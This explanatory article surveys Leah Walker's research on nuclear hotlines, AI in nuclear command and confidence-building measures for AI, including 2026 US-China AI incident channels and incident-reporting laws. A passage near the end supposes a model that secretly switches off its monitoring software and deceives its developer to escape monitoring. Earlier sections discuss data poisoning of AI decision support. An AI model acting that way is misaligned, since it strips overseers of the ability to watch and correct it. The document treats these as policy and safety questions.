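# Leah Walker on confidence-building measures for AI and strategic stability

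## Who is Leah Walker, and what did her survey of nuclear hotlines show?

Leah Walker studies how new technology affects the risk of war between nuclear-armed states. She directs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group in the Goldman School of Public Policy at the University of California, Berkeley. Her publications include an inventory of the emergency links between nuclear-armed governments (2022), a study of artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command (2023), and a set of proposals, including hotlines, for reducing the risks of AI between rival states. She co-wrote nearly all of this work, and most of it concerns the old arms control problem of how governments that do not trust each other can avoid a war that none of them wants.

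Walker's current title is Lab Director, according to her contributor page at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. She was the lab's assistant director in April 2024, according to the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance's *BISG Annual Report 2024* (2024). The report also lists her previous job as a senior defense associate at the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that brings technologists and policymakers together. There she worked on nuclear crisis control and emerging technology. Andrew Reddie, a Berkeley professor of public policy, founded the lab in 2022 and is its faculty director. Its staff run wargames and workshops and publish on defence strategy, technology governance and industrial competition.

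### Why rivals install hotlines

A hotline is a communication link that governments or militaries set up in advance for use in a crisis. The best-known one connects Washington and Moscow. They signed the memorandum that created it in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, a dispute over Soviet missiles in Cuba, had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Walker and Andrew Facini (2022) recount in *Atlas of Crisis Communications* that Jess Gorkin, the editor of Parade magazine, and the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling had both argued for a direct line before 1962. People still call the hotline the red telephone, but it now carries a secure form of email over satellite and fibre-optic cable.

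That hotline is a standard example of a confidence-building measure (CBM), a step, usually voluntary and non-binding, that makes rivals more predictable to each other and lowers the risk of unwanted conflict. It left both arsenals intact but gave the two governments a way to deal with inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more intense through actions that nobody intended to have that effect. For example, if a missile on a test flight strays towards a rival's territory, the rival's commanders have minutes to guess its purpose. An immediate message from the government that fired it would give them something to go on besides their worst guess.

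The same example shows how a hotline can support strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to escalate a crisis. A leader who fears that an attack is under way has a reason to fire before losing the weapons. A hotline can weaken that incentive by making a mistaken fear of attack less likely.

A hotline can be useful even between states that distrust each other and might lie, as long as both want to avoid an accidental war and have some assurance that messages really come from the other government. A government whose missile has gone astray gains nothing from letting its rival believe the launch was deliberate, and the rival can compare the explanation with what its own sensors show next. The case for a hotline is much weaker when the sender would gain from deception, as an attacker would if it wanted to keep its target calm for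 a few more minutes.

Walker made a related point in *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2022), a post she wrote alone for the Institute for Security and Technology. Friendly governments can set up dedicated lines, she observed, but competitors and adversaries do so more often because they need a way to communicate when distrust has closed the ordinary channels. By her account, the Washington–Moscow line carried messages after President Kennedy's assassination in 1963, and again during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 and the India–Pakistan war of 1971. She wrote that governments can use hotlines to negotiate, warn, or threaten.

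### What the Atlas lists

In July 2022, Walker and Facini set out to list every publicly known hotline between states with nuclear weapons. They used only public sources and asked readers to report any link they had missed. Their short reference work has three regional maps, each with a table of links and a few lines on the history and condition of each link. A colour code separates active links from inactive ones. The tables hold 26 entries: nine for Europe and the North Atlantic, eight for the Pacific and North Asia, and nine for South Asia (where they also put a hotline between Israel and Russia).

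Fifteen of the Atlas's 26 entries cover just three pairs of states, with five each for the United States and Russia, the United States and China, and India and Pakistan. One entry links Russia to NATO, so it doesn't belong to any pair of states. The nine states with nuclear weapons form 36 possible pairs, and the Atlas has entries for only ten of them.

| State | Listed link with | No listed link with |
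|---|---|---|
| Russia | United States, United Kingdom, France, China, Israel | India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| United States | Russia, United Kingdom, China, India | France, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |
| China | United States, Russia, India | United Kingdom, France, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |
| India | United States, China, Pakistan | Russia, United Kingdom, France, Israel, North Korea |
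| United Kingdom | United States, Russia | France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |
| France | Russia | United States, United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |
| Israel | Russia | United States, United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Pakistan | India | United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, China, Israel, North Korea |
| North Korea | none | all eight others |

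Some gaps matter more than others. France and the United Kingdom are allies and neighbours whose leaders can almost certainly reach each other, so a blank there most likely reflects secrecy or a link too ordinary to report. Even the entry for the United States and the United Kingdom rests partly on inference, since Walker and Facini judged it "very likely" that such close military partners have direct lines. North Korea's gaps matter more. It has no listed link with any nuclear-armed state, including the United States. The two Koreas built a network of hotlines, but the Atlas leaves it out because South Korea has no nuclear weapons.

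A hotline's entry in the tables also does not necessarily mean that it still works. Walker and Facini called the South Asian links "arguably the world's most necessary", but their notes give evidence of recent upkeep for only one of the five between India and Pakistan. Recent reports suggested that engineers had moved that line, which connects the heads of the two militaries and was long notorious for noise, to fibre-optic cable. Walker and Facini did not know whether the line between sector commanders along the Line of Control in Kashmir still worked, and they found the status of the prime ministers' line unclear after several interruptions. Experts assumed that the foreign ministries' link was obsolete. The two governments agreed on a terrorism hotline after the 2008 attack in Mumbai, but it may never have come into service. The line between Israel and Russia, which the two countries set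 up in 2015 to avoid clashes over Syria, had "effectively ceased" to carry traffic.

The dates in the Atlas need checking before anyone reuses them. The tables date the Washington–Moscow line to 1964, while the text gives 1963, the year of the memorandum. The tables list the line between the United Kingdom and Russia under 1996, though the text places its creation in the years after the Cuban crisis. The line between the Chinese and Russian leaders has a date of 1988 in the tables and April 1996 in the text. The tables also put the US–China space hotline in the 1990s, but the notes cite a November 2015 Financial Times report on its creation. These discrepancies don't affect the count of pairs, but they mean the Atlas works better as a record of who has agreed to talk to whom than as a chronology.

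### Working lines and unwilling leaders

A list of links cannot show whether anyone will answer, a problem Walker had discussed two months before the Atlas in her post on Ukraine. That post is the clearest statement of her individual view. She named several conditions for a useful hotline. Engineers have to keep it current, because a leader used to instant encrypted messages will not turn to a slow teletype in an emergency. Staff have to negotiate its procedures in detail and rehearse them. Perhaps most critically, she thought, leaders must want to talk and believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. Even in the best network in the world, she wrote, a participant "might decide to simply not pick up the phone".

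Her evidence from the war in Ukraine, then three months old, was mixed. By all indications, the lines between Washington and Moscow worked. In the first weeks of the invasion, the two militaries had added a deconfliction line, a tactical link to prevent accidental clashes between nearby forces. It was probably modeled on one they had used in Syria. But there was no public sign that the leaders' hotline had carried any messages about the war. The US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, spoke on 13 May 2022 for the first time since the invasion began in February.

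Walker concluded that hotlines had neither tempered nor solved the war in Ukraine, but that they may have helped to limit escalation between nuclear powers. The "may" is appropriate, because Russia and NATO did not fight each other directly, but nobody can tell from public sources how much of that was due to the hotlines and how much to fear of the consequences. She then called the ability to send near-instant messages "undoubtedly" stabilising, which is a stronger claim than her evidence supports. She also described new channels in a crisis as low-hanging fruit. That fits a quick tactical line like the one for Ukraine, but it is hard to reconcile with her earlier remark that such links are harder to establish and maintain than people suppose.

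Two episodes between the United States and China show what happens when one side is unwilling to use a hotline. The first began on the night of 7 May 1999, when American aircraft, flying in NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin had agreed two years earlier to set up a hotline between them. The bombing was close to the kind of event a hotline is meant for, since Washington called it an accident and China suspected it was deliberate. Clinton expressed regret in public on 8 May and wrote to Jiang on 9 May, according to a chronology from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He could not get Jiang on the telephone. His press secretary, Joe Lockhart, told reporters that Clinton was willing to talk when Jiang was ready and that diplomatically "the ball would be in his court", according to a transcript at the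 American Presidency Project. The two men finally spoke on the night of 14 May, a week after the bombing.

In testimony republished by the USC US-China Institute, Stanley Roth, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, later complained of an "inexplicable delay" in Jiang's willingness to accept the call. He did not mention a broken circuit. Walker and Facini reported that the presidents did not use the hotline during the episode and, as far as they could find, had never used it.

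The second episode came on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The United States regarded it as a surveillance craft, while Beijing maintained that it was a civilian weather research airship that had drifted off course. According to a statement quoted in the South China Morning Post, the Pentagon asked immediately after the shooting for a secure call between Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. Within a week the Chinese defence ministry confirmed the refusal. Its spokesman, Tan Kefei, said the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue", in a statement carried by The Washington Times (2023). The two defence ministries had agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but Walker and Facini had already noted that the ministries rarely used it and that Austin had voiced frustration at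 failing to reach his counterparts.

The request clearly arrived in 2023, since China refused it and then gave its reasons. A technical failure would have meant a dead line, a garbled message, or a message whose sender nobody could confirm. Engineers can reduce failures of that kind, but they can do little about a government that regards taking the call as a concession. In both episodes China was on the receiving end of American force, and silence let it show anger without doing anything more dangerous. The delay may also have had more ordinary causes, such as officials lacking the authority to answer before the leadership had settled on a position.

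Beijing's two refusals show that a government won't necessarily answer a hotline just because it exists, but they don't establish that Beijing would ignore a call in a nuclear emergency. Neither the bombing nor the balloon led the two countries to expect missiles, and Beijing risked little by not answering. Refusals also make news, whereas a successful call may leave no public trace, so the known cases probably overstate how often hotlines fail.

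### CATALINK

The most ambitious attempt to improve on the existing hotlines is CATALINK, whose name joins "cataclysm" and "link". The idea came from a January 2019 workshop at Stanford University, where Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, suggested rebuilding the hotline on open hardware and modern encryption. *Last Chance* (2020), a report published by the Nautilus Institute and two partner organisations, set out the full design. The Institute for Security and Technology now runs the project. Its website lists the Atlas under CATALINK, along with a 2021 *Foreign Policy* article in which Walker and Sahil Shah called for a new generation of nuclear hotlines.

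CATALINK has two main parts. The Puck is a small, durable computer that only encrypts and sends short text messages, and possibly images or voice. Its designers wanted as few components as possible and open designs for all of them, including the processor, so that a suspicious government could inspect the plans and have the chips made in a factory it trusts. Each government would choose its own cipher, and users would exchange secret keys in person before any crisis. The second part, the Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communication System (ROCCS), is a relay network that would send the encrypted message by any route that still worked, whether commercial internet, satellite, radio or a mesh of relays at sea. Each relay in the mesh could pass messages to its neighbours, so losing one would not break the connection.

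The network would run all the time, because equipment that sits idle until an emergency tends to fail when it is needed, and because a constant stream of encrypted traffic hides when leaders begin to talk. The designers estimated that it would take about ten minutes, at best, to start the device, write and send a message, and have the recipient decrypt and read it. Messages that both sides had agreed and translated beforehand would shorten this. Ten minutes is tolerable for ending a war that has begun, but it is a long time for a leader who has a warning of incoming missiles and may have little more than that to decide.

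In theory, CATALINK would close the gaps in the Atlas by giving each of the nine nuclear commanders a Puck. The network would connect all 36 pairs, including the 26 for which Walker and Facini found no link. States have to negotiate bilateral hotlines one at a time, and Walker noted in a 2022 post that no multilateral crisis system was then active. South Korea, Japan and the United States opened a three-way line in 2023, but they are allies, and only the United States has nuclear weapons.

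It is less clear whether CATALINK would help when leaders are unwilling to answer. Its designers conceded that the system would be useless if leaders ignored it, and they proposed daily test signals, regular rehearsals and agreed expectations about how fast to reply. Such habits might make answering routine enough that it no longer looks like a concession, though they would hardly have persuaded Jiang in 1999. A better argument for reliable equipment is that when both sides know a line works, the caller can recognise a refusal, as in 2023, rather than wonder whether silence means a severed cable or a decision to attack. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, offers some support for this argument. In February 2026 the institute ran an exercise in Geneva in which participants played four fictional nuclear-armed states after damage to undersea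 cables had cut their communications. As the failures mounted, the players found it increasingly hard to tell deliberate deception from accident. The evidence is modest, since it comes from the preliminary findings of a single game, and the organiser promotes the system that the findings favour. At the same event David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, warned that even the most resilient military link fails if one party hesitates to respond.

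Progress has been slow. Under the 2020 plan, a first prototype would cost $10–12 million and take twelve months, and the network would launch with nine to fourteen states by the end of the second year. In March 2026 the institute still described CATALINK as a "blueprint". The two governments funding it, Switzerland and Germany, have no nuclear weapons and have committed money through 2027. The institute promoted the system that spring at the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in New York.

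## What did the 2023 study of AI in nuclear command find?

By the time a leader has a reason to use a hotline, warning sensors and military networks have already shaped what the leader believes is happening, and AI could change those beliefs. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) studied this earlier stage. Walker was the third of its four authors, and the US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the work. The evidence came mostly from expert discussions and a single game, in which the players trusted advice from machines less than advice from people.

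### Always and never

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers to the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. It is a patchwork of equipment and procedures. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

These systems must ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call this the "always/never" problem. The two requirements conflict. For instance, an extra confirmation step before launch makes an accident less likely, but it also gives an attacker another way to block an authorized launch. A state that puts more weight on "never" tends to build a system that fails safe, so the weapons stay put when something breaks, while one that puts more weight on "always" tends to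 build a system that fails deadly.

Wehsener and colleagues identified four places where AI could enter NC3. The first is early warning, where automated systems already process data from radar, satellites and other sensors. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, could combine more sources, work faster and flag unusual behaviour by a rival's forces. But analysts and leaders often see only the output, so they cannot tell which data produced it or whether an enemy tampered with that data. A model may also fail in conditions unlike those it learned from. This is a particular problem for early warning because, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, developers have no large record of real nuclear attacks and would have to train the model on simulated ones.

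AI could also provide decision support, meaning software that organises information or suggests options while a human makes the decision. In NC3 it might recommend an alert level or a set of targets. It could give commanders better information sooner, including connections that a person would miss. But commanders may be unable to follow how the model reached its recommendation, and attackers gain another system to target. The extreme case is Perimetr, a Soviet-built retaliation system that may be capable of full automation, although people have generally helped run it.

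In target identification, software could take into account the weather, enemy defences and likely civilian deaths, and choose new targets quickly as a war develops. Wehsener and colleagues wrote little about how this might go wrong. *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), also published by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an imagined future in which software updates target lists in real time, and false identifications and hacking escalate a crisis before people can intervene.

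Finally, AI could help carry out orders by speeding the transfer of data between leaders and weapons. Faster transfer helps a state under attack, but it shortens the time to catch a mistake. Participants in the study instead wanted AI in NC3 to give leaders more time to check for false alarms and deception.

How much of this has already happened depends on what counts as AI. Wehsener and colleagues wrote that the United States and other countries have used AI techniques in NC3 since the Cold War, which is true only if AI includes older automation. Horowitz does not count Perimetr or the Soviet warning system that raised a false alarm in 1983 as AI, because neither used machine learning. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. Secrecy makes such statements hard to check. French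 law, for example, allows the government to keep documents on nuclear weapons classified indefinitely.

### A crisis among four fictional countries

The researchers reviewed the literature and held roundtables, two workshops and a table-top exercise. Participants included senior people from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House science office, along with AI researchers, many of whom specialized in safety. The exercise was a discussion game in which players acted as officials advising a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries.

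Each round gave AI a larger role. In the first, players decided whether to adopt it and then faced a rival that matched and tried to outdo them. The second round merged the separate AI systems' data into one stream. The third fed that stream into a decision-support algorithm, which then came under attack, and the fourth added targeting. A fault in an early data source could therefore reach the targeting advice.

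The authors considered the most pronounced result to be how much players discounted the output of the decision-support tools. Some players argued that officials learn how much to doubt human intelligence, but not how much to doubt an algorithm's output. A human source can also give reasons. Several others cautioned that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence, in which case the players' preference for it was partly misplaced.

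Officials and researchers also used the same words differently. AI researchers use "explainability" to refer to technical methods for showing how a model reached its output, and those methods are still limited. Officials often meant that an expert could explain the result to them. An official who is told during a crisis that a system is explainable might expect an explanation that nobody present can give.

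Players worried a lot about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from or relies on. They kept asking how they would know it had happened. They worried most when leaders depended on one system fed by merged data, since they would have little else to compare it with. Some players suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, but the group was unsure whether engineers could do that. Even a failed attack can do harm, because a leader who suspects poisoning may reject a correct warning.

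Despite these doubts, players were willing to leave the systems running during the crisis to measure their accuracy. Some would test the systems but not use them. That separation may be difficult to maintain in practice, since a leader who has seen a warning of attack cannot easily disregard it.

Players were shown two fictional targeting tools. They found CasX, which aimed to reduce casualties, fairly unproblematic. DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation, was far more controversial, though some players thought it might suit conventional operations or be useful if it suggested ways to lower the risk. The authors did not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that casualties depend largely on physical facts, such as where people live and how powerful a weapon is, while escalation depends on what a rival leader is thinking.

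A technical participant pointed out that the same algorithm can be acceptable or dangerous depending on how people use it. Suppose a model reports that a rival is preparing to attack. If staff use the model to suggest hypotheses, they look for independent evidence before believing the report, so a false alarm takes up some of their time. If they use it to confirm hypotheses, they already suspect an attack and treat the report as proof, so the same error removes the last check on their suspicion. The report may also add very little evidence, because the model could be using data from the same faulty sensors that made the staff suspicious. Technical participants generally thought that using a model to suggest hypotheses was easier to defend.

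All of these findings need caution. Wehsener and colleagues did not report how many people played or how large the trust gap was, and they described no comparison in which players received identical advice from a person and from a machine. They promised full design documents in an appendix, but it contains only their scales of confidence-building measures, so other researchers cannot repeat the game. They acknowledged that a room of officials with little technical background would probably have produced very different results, and they regretted the lack of Chinese and Russian perspectives. They also wrote that the research "validated" many well-known risks, which is too strong, because the discussions showed that informed people worry about those risks but did not test whether the risks are real.

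### Distrust in a game and overtrust in practice

Players said they distrusted machines, but people often behave differently when using one. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine even when better evidence contradicts it. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators. A laboratory task differs greatly from a nuclear crisis, but the experiment measured behavior, which the game mostly didn't do because it relied on players' statements.

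In a deadlier case, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report that Walker also co-wrote, presents the disaster as partly a case of overtrust. According to the report, the ship's Aegis combat system wrongly identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew stuck with the first identification.

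The official investigation does not support that account. In an endorsement published with the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. He added that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types, which remained a matter of human judgment.

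The crew themselves misidentified the airliner. An operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield where the airliner had taken off, and he picked up a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft. He announced an F-14 fighter. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* places the source of the signal on the ground at the airfield, and adds that Aegis had detected the airliner's civilian signal soon after take-off. The crew did not take that signal as proof of a civilian flight, because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds. Crew members also reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. The captain had less than five minutes to decide.

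The chairman, Admiral William Crowe, was hardly neutral. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he first told the public the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, while the investigators found it climbing and inside the corridor. He also doubted that the crew's errors had changed the outcome. His statement about the sensors is more credible because it fits the investigators' finding that the ship's data showed the plane climbing.

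Flight 655 is therefore weak evidence that people trust machines too much, and better evidence that people under pressure can misread a machine that is working. Overtrust may still have played a part. Shoker and colleagues report that the commander of a nearby ship, USS Sides, correctly judged the plane to be civilian but kept quiet because he thought Aegis had better information. If so, he credited the system with an ability it did not have. The case also shows that good sensors are not enough. Crowe recommended further work on the displays, including a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

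The distrust in the 2023 game may not last. Horowitz suggests that users often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally learn roughly what it can do. Too little trust is also dangerous, since a leader might ignore a system that has correctly identified a false alarm. Wehsener and colleagues wondered whether greater familiarity would help officials judge AI systems. Research by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn suggests that it depends on how much they learn, because people with only a little knowledge of AI tended to be overconfident in it. A short briefing could therefore make a sceptical official too trusting. But Horowitz stresses that nobody yet has the evidence to test how AI affects nuclear stability.

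### Four families of measures

Wehsener and colleagues saw little prospect of a full arms control treaty for AI. Governments were unsure what they would gain or lose from one, and it was unclear whether a treaty should limit the technology or particular uses of it. The researchers turned instead to confidence-building measures, which they sorted into four families. These contain twelve scales, each running from steps that need little effort and international collaboration to steps that need a lot of both.

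| Family | What it covers | Example at the low end | Example at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and non-use of AI | Limits on AI in NC3, weapons and contested areas | An official rules out an AI "dead hand" that would launch weapons automatically | Nuclear-armed states sign a multilateral agreement |
| Safety and responsible use | Testing standards, human oversight, protection against data poisoning | An official promises internal testing standards for nuclear systems | Several countries agree on standards and accept inspections |
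| Communication and crisis response | Hotlines, emergency teams, tracing attacks on AI systems | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an AI incident | The American, Russian and Chinese leaders speak on a shared hotline |
| Collaboration and education | Contact between companies, training for officials, exchanges of doctrine | Researchers from two allied countries talk informally | The United Nations creates a working group for private companies |

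The scales work well as a list of options, but they do not show which measures would reduce danger most. The exercise cannot show this either, because participants proposed measures without testing whether any of them would have changed the course of the crisis. The scales also treat effort and collaboration as one quantity. A government that removed AI from its own warning system would make a large effort with no collaboration, and it has no obvious place on the scale.

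Events since 2023 offer a partial test. On communication, the American and Chinese militaries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Agreeing to sign is a small step, and the signature alone would not settle much, because Beijing has refused to take calls in the past.

Players in the exercise had already noticed a problem with shared testing standards. Each side has some reason to help its rival test warning systems well, because good testing makes false alarms less likely, but the same help could make the rival's weapons more effective. Horowitz thinks the easiest measures would resemble permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because they would improve safety without adding capability. He concedes that nobody knows how to do this for AI.

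Governments have made the most progress on human control. In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This non-binding commitment between two rivals falls in the middle of the 2023 study's scales. The high end looks harder to reach. Shanahan notes that the draft of a US-led declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear decisions, but that the final version did not mention nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed the declaration.

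President Donald Trump and Xi went further in one respect when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But "involved" is weaker than "control", and a person who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds would arguably satisfy it. Bessent was describing the agreement in a television interview, and neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

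Some states may find such promises harder to make than others. Horowitz argues that a state is more likely to take risks with AI when it doubts its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that fears losing its leaders and weapons in the first minutes of a war may find an automatic response attractive. He suggests that this could tempt North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, more than the United States. If he is right, the promise will be easiest for the states that least need automation.

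Shanahan's objection applies even if every nuclear state signs. A rule about who orders a launch does not cover the AI that shapes what that person believes, such as software that sorts satellite images or a language model that summarises intelligence reports. The players in 2023 could discount machine advice because they knew its source, but real leaders may not know that AI had any part in the advice they receive. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever staff use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which a government can do without waiting for its rivals.

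## Which confidence-building measures did the 2023 workshop propose for AI, and can they work?

Governments may summarise intelligence reports with commercial AI software, or with a close relative of a product anyone can use. In 2023, OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on the dangers that such products could create between states. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society proposed six kinds of confidence-building measure. By late 2026, governments were doing similar things in a few areas, but mostly by requiring companies to report to domestic regulators, which gives rival governments very little information.

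The proceedings, by Sarah Shoker and colleagues, appeared in August 2023 with 23 named authors, and Walker's contribution is hard to identify. Only Shoker, who led the OpenAI team, and Reddie are marked as significant contributors. Walker is listed alphabetically after them, under a note that all the authors contributed ideas, writing or editorial advice. The closest statement of her own position is a short summary that she, Reddie and Shoker wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that September. The named authors worked for AI companies, universities and think tanks, none of them Chinese. Some participants stayed anonymous, but the proposed measures mostly reflect what one side thought both sides might accept.

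### Why voluntary measures?

The workshop dealt with foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Shoker and colleagues argued that weapons treaties do not cover them. Negotiators under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for example, work on things they have identified as weapons. A model that writes text or makes video is not obviously a weapon, but it can still affect a war. In March 2022, a fake video circulated in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine told his soldiers to surrender.

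Developers also tend to discover what a model can do only after training it, so a treaty that listed dangerous capabilities could be out of date before anyone ratified it. Private companies build most of these models and do not sign treaties, but voluntary measures can include them. Such measures also need fewer parties, put less of a government's credibility at stake and are easier to revise.

It is also easier to abandon. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, a follow-up that Walker co-wrote, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) accepted that a government can revoke such a measure to protest against a rival's behaviour. But they pointed out that Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches after invading Ukraine, under an exchange that dates from the Cold War. That is encouraging, but events involving AI are much harder to define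 than a missile launch.

The proceedings also treat safety and performance as separate lines of research. If they are, rivals can share ways to make a model refuse requests for bomb-making details without helping each other make it better at physics. The separation holds well enough for refusals, but less well for red teaming, the deliberate probing of a system for flaws and dangerous capabilities, because finding a dangerous capability also reveals something about performance.

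Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had made related proposals in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems that act without direct human control, especially in the air and at sea. The agreement was meant to reduce accidental escalation and make it clearer how far people had intended a machine's actions. Cold War rules for encounters between rival navies had a similar purpose. Reddie, Shoker and Walker acknowledged this work and thought their own added attention to civilian as well as military uses of AI, and measures specific to foundation models instead of general areas for cooperation. They thought generative AI could start a crisis but was perhaps more likely to worsen one that had begun for other reasons.

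### A hotline for AI incidents

When software is involved in military decisions, a rival may be unable to tell whether a person ordered an action, a machine malfunctioned, or someone misread a machine's output. A hotline would let the government responsible explain what happened. The workshop's participants, who knew that Beijing had refused a call over the balloon that February, warned that hotlines may work only between states that see the risks of AI in much the same way and believe that talking reduces them. Shoker and colleagues added that with three major military powers, rather than the Cold War's two, one might exploit crisis communication between the others.

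The United States and China have since agreed to build something of this kind. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan in September 2026, and that the proposal did not include export controls on computer chips. The system was meant for AI incidents that could threaten national security, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. Within a week, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel". The White House wrote that it was for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI incidents", according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

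The difference in names matters less than the lack of a clear definition of the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. Reddie, Shoker and Walker wrote in 2023 that each measure would need a timetable, a division of work between government and companies, and named staff with clear authority, but on the public evidence the channel has none of these yet.

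Still, an agreed channel between these two governments is more than they had in 2023. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is quoted describing the summit's crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The channel resembles the workshop's proposal, but that isn't evidence that the workshop influenced it. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War red telephone, a precedent anyone could have drawn on.

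### Who would report what to whom?

Companies will often know about an AI incident before any government does, so the workshop also proposed incident sharing. Aviation and healthcare routinely share reports of accidents and near misses to help others avoid them. Shoker and colleagues gave the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain. The settings of its new touchscreen controls confused the crew, which contributed to a collision in 2017 that killed ten sailors. Public databases of AI incidents already existed in 2023, but they held mostly journalists' investigations. Participants wanted a similar database for international security, perhaps with an organisation to respond to incidents, like the emergency teams that handle computer break-ins.

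The workshop participants could not settle what counted as an "incident". One possibility was to separate dangerous new abilities, such as designing a chemical or biological agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. They also could not say why a company would join an incident-reporting scheme, or how it could report accurately while protecting its trade secrets and its users' privacy. Other industries protect such information with anonymised data, confidentiality agreements and trusted third parties, all of which need money and staff.

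American states have since made some incident reporting mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report within 72 hours. A company with a legal duty to report needs no other reason to take part, but these laws do not build confidence between rivals because the reports go to a domestic regulator.

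Suppose an American company discovers that an unreleased model has secretly switched off the software that monitors it. California's definition of a reportable incident covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But it excludes behaviour that the developer was deliberately trying to provoke in a test. The same behaviour could therefore be reportable if it happened during ordinary work but exempt if it happened during a test designed to provoke it.

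| Who tells whom | When | What Beijing would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The company tells other AI companies | If they have an arrangement to share incidents | Nothing, unless Chinese companies take part or the warning leaks |
| The company tells California | Within 15 days, if the legal definition applies | Nothing directly, since the report is confidential; perhaps a trace in an anonymised annual summary |
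| The company tells the public | When it publishes test results with a released model | Whatever the company describes |
| Washington tells Beijing | If Washington considers the incident serious enough | That an American model misbehaved, and perhaps that people have it under control |

The domestic report could still help, because officials cannot warn a rival about something they have not heard of. Workshop participants worried that policymakers may not know what AI inside their own borders can do. California's officials may pass a report to the federal government, but 15 days, or even 72 hours, is far too slow for a military crisis.

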